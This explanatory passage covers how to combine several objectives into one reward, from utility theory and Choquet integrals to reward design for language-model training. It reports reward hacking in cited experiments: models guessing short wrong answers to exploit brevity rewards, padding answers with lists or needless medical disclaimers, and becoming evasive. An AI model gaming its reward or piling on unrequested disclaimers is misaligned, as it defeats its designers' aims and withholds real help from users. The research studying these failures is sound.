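| a + b − ab | from 0 up to, but not including, 1 | −log(1 − a) |
| (a + b)/(1 + ab) | between −1 and 1 | ½·log((1 + a)/(1 − a)) |

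The last rule is useful when components can be good or bad, since 0.5 and −0.5 cancel, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.8. Taking the larger of two values is continuous and associative, but not strictly increasing. No change of scale φ turns it into addition, because combining a with itself gives a, so φ(a) would have to equal 2φ(a).

The rule a + b − ab also leads to a particular utility function. Suppose amounts add up, as kilos do, and f gives the worth of an amount. If the worth of two batches together must follow this rule, then

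f(s + t) = f(s) + f(t) − f(s)f(t).

Here 1 − f turns sums into products, meaning 1 − f(s + t) = (1 − f(s))(1 − f(t)). This is a variant of Cauchy's equation, so 1 − f must be an exponential. If worth increases with t, then f(t) = 1 − e^(−wt), with w positive. With w = 1, one unit is worth 0.63, two units 0.86 and three units 0.95.

a + b − ab is still not a good way to combine objectives, because the total approaches 1 as either component approaches 1, whatever the other component is. For example, an accurate but dangerous answer would score close to 1.

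### When weights can put safety first

Whether a weighted sum can give one objective absolute priority also depends on the range of the lower-priority objectives and the smallest possible change in the higher-priority one. Suppose a driving system counts collisions and scores comfort from 0 to 100. With a weight of 1 on comfort and −101 on collisions, avoiding one collision outweighs any gain in comfort. In general, the size of the higher-priority objective's weight must exceed the total weighted range of the lower-priority objectives divided by the smallest possible change in the higher-priority objective.

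A weighted sum can also enforce strict priority across several levels. If traffic violations and discomfort each take whole values from 0 to 9, weights of 100 for collisions, 10 for violations and 1 for discomfort rank drives strictly by priority, just as comparing numbers digit by digit does. But the weights grow quickly with the number of levels. A reward with 34 pass-or-fail terms in strict priority, each weighted twice as much as the next, needs a top weight of about 8.6 billion if the lowest is 1. A standard 32-bit floating-point number has only 24 binary digits of precision, so rounding would erase the lowest terms.

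When safety and comfort vary continuously, no weight on safety is large enough to ensure that the safer drive always scores higher. Suppose both range from 0 to 1, with a weight of 1,000 on safety and 1 on comfort. A drive that is safer by 0.0005 gains half a point, but it still scores lower if the other drive is more comfortable by a full point. A larger weight shrinks the safety differences that comfort can outweigh but doesn't eliminate them.

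A nonlinear aggregate can't give safety strict priority over comfort either. Each level of safety would need its own interval of totals, running from the least comfortable drive to the most comfortable, and the intervals couldn't overlap. Each interval would therefore contain a different rational number, so there would have to be at least as many rational numbers as levels of safety. But there are uncountably many levels of safety and only countably many rational numbers.

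Even when outcomes come in steps, their expected values can vary continuously because probabilities can. At a weight of 101, a drive with comfort 100 and a 99% chance of one collision scores 100 − 99.99 = 0.01, more than the 0 for a drive with no comfort and no risk. To prevent this, the designer needs to know the smallest nonzero difference in collision risk between any two policies. If it is 0.001, the weight must exceed 100,000. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that a single reward may be enough when the environment is known and fixed. Their axioms are for designers who want to state a goal without knowing the environment.

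The axioms build on a theorem that Melvin Hausner published in 1954. If preferences over lotteries satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence, but not necessarily continuity, then a list of utilities, of unspecified length, represents them. The first utility ranks the lotteries, and each later one only breaks ties. Shakerinava and colleagues get their two numbers, safety and expected reward, by adding a "Safety First" axiom and keeping continuity among safe lotteries. The axiom ranks any lottery that risks one particular outcome below every safe lottery.

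For decisions over time they add memorylessness. Each event must either leave the ranking of everything that could follow unchanged, or end the story so that nothing afterwards matters. Suppose a step earns r, and what follows is safe with probability p and has a second utility of v. The two utilities from that step on are then

(p − 1, p·r + γv).

The factor p appears because the unsafe outcome cancels rewards the agent has already earned. An agent that earns 10 now and then faces a 10% risk of disaster gets credit for only 9. A designer who kept separate totals for safety and reward would miss this.

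Shakerinava and colleagues compare the lexicographic objective with penalties and constraints in a path-planning example, where the shortest route to a target crosses a dangerous area. A penalty, or a constraint that tolerates a little risk, leads to a path that cuts through part of the area. The lexicographic objective, or a constraint that allows no risk, leads to a path that avoids the area entirely.

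### Flattening each reward before adding

Designers who can accept some trade-offs often don't need to give one reward absolute priority over another. They just don't want a large gain on one reward to make up for a failure on another. One way to prevent this is to pass each reward through a curve that flattens at the top and then add the results, so the total still has one term per component.

In language-model training, rewards often come from reward models, which learn from people's choices between pairs of responses. The usual Bradley–Terry model assumes that people prefer response 1 to response 2 with probability σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, point out that rewards fitted this way aren't automatically utilities. They start from the goal that the trained model should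 respond as the original model would, but with each response weighted by the probability that it is good, and from this they derive a curve for transforming the rewards.

Training usually maximises the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. When the penalty has a strength of 1, the best policy multiplies each response's original probability by e^u, where u is its reward, and then rescales. To multiply by the probability of being good instead, u must be the logarithm of that probability. If "good" means that people would prefer the response to some reference response with reward r_ref, then

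u = log σ(r − r_ref).

The log-sigmoid curve gives −0.007 to a response 5 points above the reference, −0.69 to one level with it, and −5.007 to one 5 points below. Its values stay below zero but have no lower limit, and far below the reference it is almost a straight line. If one response beats the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9%, training on the raw reward multiplies the second's probability relative to the first by about 10, compared with the original model. Training on the log-sigmoid reward multiplies it by 1.01.

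For several rewards, the sum of the logs is the log of a product. It is therefore the log of the probability that the response is good in every respect, provided that the judgements on different properties of a given response are independent. This is a strong assumption, since a rater who dislikes a response's tone may mark it down for everything. An example shows what the sum changes:

| Chance of beating the reference | First response | Second response |
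|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 90% | 45% |
| Harmlessness | 90% | 99% |
| Both, if independent | 81% | 45% |
| Sum of raw rewards | 4.4 | 4.4 |

The raw sum can't tell the two apart, while the transformed sum favours the first by a factor of 1.8.

Wang and colleagues tested this on a small version of Google's PaLM 2, with public data on helpfulness and harmlessness. With one reward at a time, the transformed reward gave better results than the raw reward at every distance from the original model. It also reduced two tricks that raw rewards encouraged, formatting answers as lists and telling people to consult a professional. With both rewards, the sum of the transformed rewards beat the best of nine weighted sums, even when the trained model stayed close to the original and had little opportunity to exploit errors in the reward models. This suggests that better balance between the two rewards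 accounts for part of the gain.

The choice of reference replaces the choice of weights. A lower reference for helpfulness makes that reward flatten sooner, so training concentrates on harmlessness. For helpfulness alone, the researchers set the reference at the 85th percentile of rewards for the original model's responses. Using zero as the reference for every prompt gave worse results than the raw reward. Bradley–Terry rewards are comparable only between responses to the same prompt, so zero can be far too high for one prompt and too low for another.

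Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2026), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, take their curve from economics. The Inada conditions describe a good, such as bread, whose first crumbs are enormously valuable to a starving person and whose extra value falls towards zero as the supply grows. In its best-performing form, the transform of a reward r with threshold τ is

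- ln(r − τ + 1) if r is above τ;
- 2(r − τ) if r is at or below τ.

This transform is looser than the Inada conditions that inspired it, which require an infinite slope at zero. Its slope is 1 just above the threshold and 2 below it. The logarithm slows gains above the threshold but doesn't cap them, although other settings of the transform do. Below the threshold, the penalty is linear. The main experiment transformed only the harmlessness reward, so a harmlessness score 10 points below the threshold incurs a 20-point penalty, which 20 extra points of helpfulness offset.

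The experiment used Gemma 2B, a small open model, and a larger model as the judge. Leaving out ties, the judge preferred the transformed version to a plain sum in 75% of comparisons on harmlessness and 52% on helpfulness. Maura-Rivero and colleagues also removed each half of the transform in turn. Counting each tie as half a win against the plain sum, the results were:

| Above the threshold | Slope below it | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
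|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm | 2 | 61% | 52% |
| Logarithm | 1 | 57% | 27% |
| Straight line | 2 | 57% | 59% |

Most of the improvement came from the steeper penalty for low scores. Without it, the model became evasive. Replacing the logarithm with a straight line reduced harmlessness slightly and increased helpfulness by more, so this experiment gives little reason to flatten the curve at high scores. The plain sum was also a weak baseline. The model trained on it added a string of medical disclaimers when asked about food and culture. Maura-Rivero and colleagues caution that they tested only a small model and that the results depend on the settings.

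The curves differ in which end they limit:

| Curve | As the reward rises | As the reward falls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 − e^(−x) | approaches 1 | falls exponentially, with no floor |
| Log-sigmoid | approaches 0 | falls in almost a straight line, with no floor |
| Inada-based, as used | rises logarithmically, with no ceiling | falls in a straight line, with no floor |
| SFELLA | rises logarithmically, with no ceiling | falls exponentially, with no floor |
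| Sigmoid, σ(x) | approaches 1 | approaches 0 |

If a curve has no floor, one terrible score can outweigh any number of good scores that have ceilings. But a small chance of an extreme score can also dominate the average, even if the score is extreme only because of a reward model error. The plain sigmoid avoids this problem but hardly distinguishes a bad response from a disastrous one.

### Is twice as much good worth twice as much?

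Philosophers face the same choice when the component is the amount of good in the world. The linear utility hypothesis applies additivity to parts of the universe. Under this hypothesis, the worth of a happy life doesn't depend on what exists elsewhere, so n copies of a happy planet are worth n times as much as one.

Its best-known difficulty is Pascal's mugging. A stranger asks for $5 and promises to use magic powers to save an enormous number of lives. If you think there is a 1 in 10²⁰ chance that the stranger is honest, a promise to save 10³⁰ lives has an expected value of 10¹⁰ lives. However small a probability you choose, the stranger can promise enough lives to outweigh it.

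Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that the alternatives are uncomfortable too. Someone has a ticket for one more year of happy life and can trade it repeatedly. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and multiplies the chance of getting them by 0.999. Every trade looks worthwhile, but after 50,000 of them the chance is less than 1 in 10²¹. So a theory must either:

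- be reckless, and give up any sure gain for a tiny enough chance of a large enough one;
- be timid, and sometimes refuse an arbitrarily large increase in a gain to avoid a slightly lower chance of getting it;
- allow A to be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

For anyone who maximises expected value, being reckless is the same as having no upper limit on value. Suppose instead that x years are worth 1 − e^(−x/100). The first three trades raise the expected value from 0.01 to 0.997, and the fourth lowers it to 0.996. Someone with these values stops at 1,000 years and wouldn't accept a 0.1% lower chance in exchange for any number of extra years. Beckstead and Thomas find such a limit hard to believe for many goods, and harder still for bad things, since extra years of misery don't seem to become less bad as they accumulate.

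They also object that if value is bounded, distant events that nobody can influence may change which act is best. Suppose a total good of t is worth t/(1 + t), and you must choose between adding 1 unit for sure and an even chance of adding 3 units or nothing. If nothing else exists, the sure unit is better, with an expected value of 0.5 against 0.375. If 10 units already exist in another galaxy, the gamble is better, with 0.919 against 0.917. You would therefore need to know how much good exists in the other galaxy before deciding whom to help here.

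The curve 1 − e^(−t) avoids this particular reversal. Ten units elsewhere multiply every difference by e^(−10), so the order of the gambles stays the same. But the shrinking matters if there is another component, such as the sacrifice involved in helping. A sacrifice of 0.01 is worth making to add the first unit of good, which is worth 0.63, but not the eleventh, which is worth 0.00003. The curve also has no floor. Only straight lines and exponentials keep all choices between gambles the same regardless of the fixed amount elsewhere, and neither has both a ceiling and a floor if totals can be any positive or negative number.

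A ceiling on the sum of people's utilities also conflicts with Harsanyi's premises. Suppose ten people can either each get a utility of 0.4 for certain or take a single fair coin flip that gives all of them 1 or all of them 0. Everyone prefers the coin flip, because its expected utility is 0.5 for each person. But if the combined value is 1 − e^(−t), where t is the sum of their utilities, the certain option scores 0.98 and the coin flip scores 0.50.

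The LessWrong post *more on the linear utility hypothesis and the leverage prior* describes a more basic problem with linear utility. Some defenders of linearity reply to the mugger that being the one person who can affect n others should have a probability of only about 1/n, which cancels the size of the promise. The post considers a series of possible worlds, each containing many copies of you. In the first, the mugger's claim is false. The second is far larger, and the claim is true for some of the copies. The third is the same size as the second, but the claim is false. The fourth is larger still, and the claim is again true for some copies, and so on. Whether paying looks right depends on where the list stops, because the expected value behaves like 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + …, which has no sum. If so, the linear utility hypothesis gives no consistent ranking at all, and it recommends neither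 paying nor refusing. Bounded utilities avoid this problem because they always have an expected value.

One argument for linearity is that far-away events can't affect how good something is here. The post answers with a case where you can save either Alice or Bob, and you learn that an exact copy of Alice is safely on the way to another planet. That seems to be a reason to save Bob, who would otherwise be gone completely. People who think each copy's experiences matter separately won't be persuaded, but the case shows that the argument mostly restates the claim it is meant to support.

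The conflict between linearity and boundedness disappears if the amount of good that can exist is finite. Suppose each part of the universe has a weight, the weights add up to 1, and the good in each part has a maximum. The total is then a weighted sum of bounded components, so it is both linear and bounded. A mugger who claims to control 10³⁰ times your weight is claiming that your weight is at most 10⁻³⁰, and you can reject that as implausible. But there may be no such weights in physics. According to the post, there is no good reason to invent them, since that would mean caring less about an experience because of where it happens.

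## Components that interact

Two components interact when the value of a change in one depends on the level of the other. For example, citing a source adds more to a correct answer than to a wrong one, and a backup brake is most useful when the main brake fails. Whether a sum of separate terms can still represent preferences over interacting components depends on whether chance affects the outcome.

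### Fishburn's test

A simple test for interaction goes back to the decision theorist Peter Fishburn. Suppose the mine owner can choose between two coin tosses:

- (10, 10) on heads and (0, 0) on tails;
- (10, 0) on heads and (0, 10) on tails.

Both tosses give an even chance of 10 kilos or none of each mineral, and differ only in whether the minerals arrive together. If the owner maximises the average of f(x) + g(y), each toss is worth ½[f(10) + f(0) + g(10) + g(0)], so the owner must be indifferent between them. √x + √y passes this test because it averages 3.16 for each toss. The minimum of x and y fails because it averages 5 when the minerals arrive together and 0 when they don't.

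Components are complements if the decision-maker would rather have both or neither, and substitutes if the decision-maker would rather be sure of having one. The two brakes are substitutes because a car in which exactly one brake always works stops every time, while a car in which either both brakes work or both fail stops half the time.

Passing the test at all levels is also enough to make the aggregate separable. Suppose U(0, 0) = 0, and one coin toss gives (x, y) or (0, 0) while another gives (x, 0) or (0, y). Indifference between the two tosses means that U(x, y) = U(x, 0) + U(0, y), which has one term per component. With more components, the condition is that preferences between gambles depend only on each component's own probabilities. Decision theorists call this additive independence, and it doesn't require the terms to be linear.

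The product xy fails the test, although its logarithm, log x + log y, passes. The average of xy is 41 for a fair coin toss between (9, 9) and (1, 1), but 9 for a toss between (9, 1) and (1, 9). The average of log x + log y is 2.20 for both. The two aggregates rank outcomes identically when the outcomes are known for sure, so the components interact only if the aggregate must also rank gambles. A system that writes several answers and returns the highest-scoring one can use either aggregate.

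### The multiplicative form

Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's 1976 textbook *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* gives a form for components that interact in a regular way. Let each uᵢ run from 0 at the component's worst level to 1 at its best, and let U do the same for the whole list. Then

1 + kU = (1 + k·k₁u₁)(1 + k·k₂u₂) … (1 + k·kₙuₙ).

Here kᵢ is the value of having component i at its best and all the others at their worst. To find it, a designer can compare that outcome with a gamble that puts every component at its best with probability p and every component at its worst otherwise. The value of p that makes the two equally good is kᵢ.

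The condition behind this form is utility independence, which means that choices between gambles on some components don't depend on the levels of the others. It is weaker than additive independence, but stronger than preferential independence, which concerns only sure outcomes. For two components, with 0 as the worst level of each, the derivation is short:

1. For any fixed y, U(x, y) ranks gambles on x exactly as U(x, 0) does. Two expected-utility scales that agree on all gambles differ only in their zero and unit, so U(x, y) = U(0, y) + b(y)·U(x, 0).
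2. By the same argument for gambles on y, U(x, y) = U(x, 0) + d(x)·U(0, y).
3. Equating these gives (b(y) − 1)/U(0, y) = (d(x) − 1)/U(x, 0). The left side depends only on y and the right side only on x, so both equal a constant, k.
4. Therefore U(x, y) = U(x, 0) + U(0, y) + k·U(x, 0)·U(0, y). Writing U(x, 0) as k₁u₁ and U(0, y) as k₂u₂ gives the multiplicative form.

With both components at their best, 1 = k₁ + k₂ + k·k₁k₂, so k = (1 − k₁ − k₂)/(k₁k₂).

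| | k₁ = k₂ = 0.3 | k₁ = k₂ = 0.5 | k₁ = k₂ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| k | 4.44 | 0 | −0.82 |
| U | 0.3u₁ + 0.3u₂ + 0.4u₁u₂ | 0.5u₁ + 0.5u₂ | 0.7u₁ + 0.7u₂ − 0.4u₁u₂ |
| Even chance of both best or both worst | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Even chance of only one or only the other at its best | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Relation | complements | no interaction | substitutes |

For any number of components, the form becomes a weighted sum of the uᵢ exactly when the kᵢ add up to one. Otherwise it fails Fishburn's test, but it still ranks sure outcomes as a sum of one term per component would, because the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms. The rule a + b − ab, which gives the chance that at least one of two attempts succeeds, is the case where k₁ = k₂ = 1 and k = −1.

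The form needs only one number per component, which limits what it can express. The same k applies to every pair, so all pairs must be complements or all must be substitutes. A designer might instead want accuracy and clarity to be complements and two overlapping safety checks to be substitutes. Utility independence can also fail. Under min(x, y), the choice between a sure x of 4 and an even chance of 10 or 0 depends on y. If y is 4, the sure option has the higher expected value, 4 against 2. If y is 10, the gamble does, 5 against 4.

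### Weights on groups of components

The Choquet integral puts a weight on every group of components. According to *Axiomatic structure of k-additive capacities* (2007), the weight represents the group's importance to the decision. The group of all components has a weight of 1, and adding a component to a group never lowers its weight.

Suppose each mineral alone has a weight of 0.2 and the two together have a weight of 1. At the site (10, 4), both minerals reach 4 kilos, and this shared amount counts in full. Only one mineral has a further 6 kilos, which count at 0.2, so the site scores 4 + 1.2 = 5.2. In the same way, (10, 0) and (0, 10) score 2 and (4, 4) scores 4, so the Choquet integral picks the balanced site that no weighted sum can pick. If each mineral alone had a weight of 0.5, the Choquet integral would be an ordinary average.

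Marichal describes the Choquet integral as linear up to a reordering of its arguments. It is additive for lists that rank their components in the same order. For example, (10, 4) scores 5.2, (6, 2) scores 2.8, and their sum (16, 6) scores 8. But (10, 0) and (0, 10), which rank their components in opposite orders, score 2 each, while their sum (10, 10) scores 10. David Schmeidler showed in 1986 that this restricted additivity, together with monotonicity, characterises the Choquet integral. Requiring additivity only for lists with the same ranking therefore widens the allowed combinations from weighted sums to Choquet integrals.

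No separable function can reproduce the example's ranking. When the first mineral is more plentiful, an extra kilo of the second is worth four times as much as one of the first. When the second is more plentiful, the ratio reverses, and no pair of curves f(x) and g(y) can produce both ratios. Calculating the value also requires knowing which component is lower, so all components need a common scale. Before applying the method to accuracy and safety, a designer must decide which level of safety is equivalent to an accuracy of 0.7.

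With n components there are 2ⁿ − 2 weights to choose, or 1,022 for ten components. *Robust sustainable development assessment with composite indices aggregating interacting dimensions* (2018) calls finding them all "almost impossible" even for a fairly small set of criteria. *Stochastic Multiobjective Acceptability Analysis for the Choquet integral preference model* (2013) adopts the usual compromise of letting only pairs interact. The aggregate then has a term mᵢxᵢ for each component and a term mᵢⱼ·min(xᵢ, xⱼ) for each pair. The components in a pair are complements if mᵢⱼ is positive and substitutes if it is negative. This form needs 55 coefficients for ten components and 595 for a reward with 34 terms.

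Terms for single components and pairs can't represent every requirement. Suppose a response is worth 1 if it is correct, safe and readable, and 0 if it lacks any of these properties. Having only one or two of them is worth 0, so every term for a single component or a pair is 0. The sum of these terms is then 0 even for a response with all three properties, which is worth 1.

Language-model researchers have also used the Choquet integral outside training. *Zero-Shot Event Causality Identification via Multi-source Evidence Fuzzy Aggregation* (2025) splits the question of whether one event caused another into six sub-tasks. A language model answers each one, and a Choquet integral combines the answers. Six answers would need 62 group weights if any group of them could interact.

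### Making the interaction a component

The formula 0.3u₁ + 0.3u₂ + 0.4u₁u₂ can still be called a weighted sum if the product u₁u₂ counts as a third component. The Choquet integral can be treated the same way. In the two-mineral example, the integral equals 0.2x + 0.2y + 0.6·min(x, y), which is a weighted sum if min(x, y) counts as a component. *RIGA* (2023), which presents a method for learning a decision-maker's preferences, also writes the integral in terms of contributions from groups of components. When all components are pass-or-fail, any aggregate can be written as a constant plus a weighted sum of the components and their products.

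The reply is useful in practice because an engineer can estimate the weights with ordinary regression and the agent still gets one number. When both original components are pass or fail, the new component also measures how often they succeed together, which their separate averages leave out. In Fishburn's test, u₁ and u₂ each average ½ under both tosses, but u₁u₂ averages ½ under the toss where they succeed together and 0 under the toss where only one succeeds. With u₁u₂ included, the tosses are no longer equally good for every component, so a designer can prefer one without violating Harsanyi's indifference premise.

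But once u₁u₂ is added as a component, the original objectives no longer combine linearly. Raising u₁ from 0 to 1 adds 0.3 to the combined value if u₂ is 0 and 0.7 if u₂ is 1, so u₁ no longer has a fixed exchange rate. The proof from additivity found each weight by changing one component alone, which is impossible for u₁u₂ because u₁ and u₂ determine it. The interaction term therefore needs a separate justification, which the linearity of the final formula doesn't provide.

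### No credit for format without correctness

Researchers have tried several interacting aggregates in training. In the table, x and y are never negative, and λ is positive.

| Aggregate | One term per component? | Can a sum give the same ranking? |
|---|---|---|
| Gate: x(1 + λy) | no | only if x is never zero |
| Minimum: min(x, y) | no | no |
| Product: xy, or its square root | no | only if neither is ever zero |
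| Soft minimum: −log(e^(−x) + e^(−y)) | no | yes |
| Sum of log-sigmoids | yes | yes |

A gate pays for a secondary quality, such as brevity, only when the response is correct. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, compared a gate with other aggregates on mathematics problems. Their secondary reward was 1 for a response under 200 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) and 0 otherwise. With λ = 1, and after dividing by 2, a short correct response earned 1, a long correct one earned ½ and a wrong one earned nothing. The results for Qwen3-4B, a model with about four billion parameters, were:

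| Reward | Problems solved in at least one of four attempts | Average length in tokens | Responses both correct and short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63.4% | 310 | 11.8% |
| Equal-weight sum | 22.0% | 9 | 20.7% |
| 0.9 correctness + 0.1 brevity | 21.3% | 9 | 20.0% |
| Minimum | 21.9% | 9 | 20.5% |
| Gate | 58.1% | 175 | 33.2% |

Under the sums, the model learned to guess an answer without working it out. To see why, suppose a guess is always short and wrong, while careful work is always long and correct with probability ρ. An equal-weight sum gives the guess 1 and careful work an average of ρ, so guessing scores higher unless the model always solves the problem. With weights of 0.9 on correctness and 0.1 on brevity, careful work scores higher only if the model solves the problem more than one time in nine. With the gate, a wrong guess earns nothing, so careful work scores higher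 whenever it has any chance of success. Li and colleagues prove a version of this for an idealised form of GRPO with two pass-or-fail rewards. Their proof covers every aggregate, including nonlinear ones, that treats the rewards alike and gives credit for either one alone.

Making the components interact isn't enough, since taking their minimum also failed. The minimum gives no reward for a long correct solution, and the untrained model rarely writes short correct ones. A bare guess is right about a fifth of the time, which is probably why the model learned to guess. The gate worked better because it gives partial credit for correctness alone.

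Fixed weights sometimes worked about as well as the gate. In another experiment, the secondary reward was given for negative answers, which are rarely correct. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, Qwen3-4B solved 61.6% of problems, compared with 63.2% with the gate. But with the same weights, a smaller model solved only 4.0%, compared with 49.4% with the gate. The gate requires one reward to have priority. Li and colleagues choose it by training briefly on each reward alone and selecting the one that changes the model least. This method selected correctness every time, but they caution that a small change doesn't guarantee that a reward matches what the designer wants.

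Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, tested the same kind of gate with a looser limit of 4,000 tokens. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model with GRPO and with their own method, GDPO, which normalises each reward separately before adding them. On AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, the results were:

| Method | Brevity reward | Accuracy | Responses over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
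| GRPO | always available | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GRPO | only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO | always available | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GDPO | only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

The gate improved accuracy here but made responses longer, since a long wrong answer now scores no worse than a short wrong one. The evidence for an accuracy gain is weaker across all five benchmarks. With GRPO, accuracy rose on one benchmark, fell on three and stayed the same on one. With GDPO, it rose on three, fell slightly on one and stayed the same on one. The gate also made the effect of the weights more predictable. Lowering the weight on brevity steadily increased the share of long responses, whereas without the gate, lowering it from 1 to 0.5 had little effect.

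A gate can also make a secondary reward act as an extra reward for the primary objective. In Olaleye and colleagues' experiment with four rewards, format, length and structure counted only if the response's accuracy was above zero. The average format reward equalled the share of responses that met this condition. Its weight of 0.5 therefore acted as a bonus for getting anything right rather than for good formatting.

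If the penalty for failing a gate is too small, an agent can score higher by failing than by passing. *RUBAS* (2026), a method for training safer agents, gives −0.5 to any run that doesn't finish within its token budget. A finished run gets a score from a rubric, minus 0.6 if the final response contains no reasoning. If that rubric score is below 0.1, an agent that gives no reasoning would score higher by not finishing.

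### Products of helpfulness and safety

To train GPT-5, OpenAI scored each response for helpfulness h and safety s, both from 0 to 1, and used the product h·s as the reward (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025, *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*). A response with a severe violation has s = 0, so its reward is 0 however helpful it is. An equal-weight average would give such a response 0.5 if it were fully helpful. A refusal can still score well if it offers useful alternatives, because these count as helpful.

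In a controlled comparison, human reviewers judged 90% of the new model's responses safe, against 87% for a model trained to refuse, and rated a third fewer as clearly unsafe. They found the new model's response more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other model's in 30%. This is good evidence for the whole approach but not for multiplying h and s in particular, because no version used their sum and the two models also differed in the example responses used earlier in training and in what counted as helpful.

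The product doesn't give safety strict priority either. A fully helpful response with a safety score of 0.5 gets the same reward as a fully safe response with a helpfulness score of 0.5. A designer who finds that tradeoff unacceptable needs a threshold on safety or a curve that falls more steeply as safety decreases.

*Dynamic value alignment through preference aggregation of multiple objectives* (2023) compared ways of training traffic-light agents to reduce both waiting times and the number of stops. One agent combined the two objectives with a weighted sum, and another used a Cobb–Douglas function, which is a product of powers. In heavy traffic, each agent did poorly on one of the two measures. A third method, in which separate agents for waiting and stopping voted on each action, did about as well on each measure as the better of the first two agents.

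### The molecular-design experiment

*C-MORAL* (Gao, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of combining objectives into one value. A language model edits a molecule in which some properties, such as toxicity, fall short of a target. The edit succeeds if each of those properties improves by a set margin and every other property stays within a set margin. The test used 500 molecules for each of five tasks. Similarity to the starting molecule, scored from 0 to 1, measures how much of its structure the edit kept.

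| Training | Success with GRPO | Similarity | Success with GDPO | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 24.2% | 0.35 | 9.5% | 0.28 |
| Nonlinear aggregate | 39.7% | 0.58 | 37.3% | 0.57 |
| Nonlinear aggregate of rescaled scores | 48.9% | 0.59 | 47.0% | 0.59 |

The nonlinear aggregate was a geometric mean for GRPO and a soft minimum for GDPO, whose normalised scores can be negative. Before this training, the model had a success rate of 33.7% and a similarity of 0.58, so training on the arithmetic mean made the model worse. The rescaling passes each property through an S-shaped curve, so a change of one margin counts about equally for every property.

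The gains are large but don't show that interaction caused them. Gao and colleagues did not test an arithmetic mean of the rescaled scores, which would have had a separate term for each property. Without rescaling, a property with a margin of 1 can outweigh one with a margin of 0.1. A geometric mean avoids this, because changing one property's unit multiplies every reward by the same factor, which GRPO's normalisation removes. Some of the improvement from 24.2% to 39.7% may therefore come from better scaling.

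Gao and colleagues attribute the failure of the arithmetic mean to an inward dip in the Pareto front, as in the mining example. Such a dip is a reason to use curved contours, which a sum of square roots or logarithms also has. Both of their nonlinear aggregates rank sure outcomes in the same order as a sum does. For the geometric mean, it is the sum of the scores' logarithms, at least when the scores are positive, and for the soft minimum it is −e^(−x) − e^(−y).

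The same is true of the power means that *Projection Optimization* (2025) applies to language-model rewards, if the rewards are positive and the power p is finite. But these means fail Fishburn's test unless p is 1.

### Logical combinations of reward models

A designer who wants a response to be both helpful and harmless is asking for a logical "and". *Reward Model Aggregation*, a 2023 workshop paper by Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, proposed combining reward models with logical operations. The full version sums log-sigmoids, each of which is the log of the probability that the response is good on one property. This sum has one term per reward and passes Fishburn's test.

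Wang and colleagues also tested the method without training, by drawing up to 191 responses from the original model and returning the one with the highest combined score. The sum of log-sigmoids again beat a weighted sum of raw rewards at finding responses above the original model's median on both helpfulness and harmlessness. Since only the ranking matters here, a product of the two probabilities would have picked the same responses. The improvement came from curvature and involved no interaction under risk.

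A designer can't tell from separate reward models how judgements interact. If a response has a 50% chance of seeming helpful and a 50% chance of seeming harmless, its chance of seeming both can be anywhere from 0 to 50%. Wang and colleagues assume independence, which gives 25%, and acknowledge that the true figure may depend on interactions. The designer would have to ask raters about both properties together to measure it.

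### When the aggregate made no difference

In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback*, Williams (2024) found that the method of combining scores hardly mattered. Williams trained separate preference models for twelve principles, including factuality and toxicity, and used their combined scores to train a small language model, GPT-2-medium. The seven methods were a weighted sum, the minimum, a soft minimum, a low quantile, the median, the geometric mean and an average with a penalty for disagreement. Only the weighted sum has a separate term for each principle. All seven produced better models than a single preference model did, but the differences between them in GPT-4-Turbo's judgements were within noise.

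One possible reason is that the principles overlapped. If a response that is better on one principle is usually better on the others too, almost any increasing aggregate will favour it. Williams found fairly strong correlations between some principles, although others were only weakly related. With Li and colleagues' guesses and Gao and colleagues' molecules, by contrast, the model could raise one score sharply by sacrificing another. Williams compared the final models only at GPT-2-medium's size, so a more capable model might have exploited the differences between the aggregates.

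## Fixed weighted sums in language-model training

Developers who train language models by reinforcement learning usually score each response on several rewards and add the scores with weights chosen in advance. The sum may not match the developer's goal, so that the highest-scoring model isn't the one the developer wants. Even if it does match, it may be hard to learn from, so that training never produces the models that score highest on it.

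Comparing the weighted sums that two trained models achieve helps to tell these faults apart. If the model the developer prefers has the lower sum, the sum does not match the developer's goal. If the preferred model has the higher sum and the other model was trained on that sum, the training did not maximize the sum.

### From several scores to one signal

*100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, describes the usual rewards. An accuracy reward is typically 1 for a correct answer and 0 or −1 for a wrong one. A format reward uses similar values for following a prescribed structure, such as putting the reasoning before the answer. Length rewards either favour brevity or penalise responses that exceed a limit.

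The weights vary widely. *OmniSapiens* (2026), which trains a model to interpret social behaviour, weights the task at 0.8, format at 0.2 and length at 0.75. *Magistral* (2025) describes a reasoning model that earned an extra 0.1 for keeping to one language. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines a reward model's score for general quality with penalties for bad format and excess length. Some recipes do more than add weighted terms. In *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025), the accuracy score depends on length, and a format violation overrides that score. A weighted sum then combines the result with a penalty for repetition.

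GRPO then turns the weighted sum into a training signal by comparing several responses to the same prompt. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the documentation for a widely used training library, explains that the algorithm takes each response's weighted sum, subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the response's advantage. Training makes a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) explains that the group average replaces a critic, a second trained model that older methods use to estimate the expected reward. Removing the critic saves memory.

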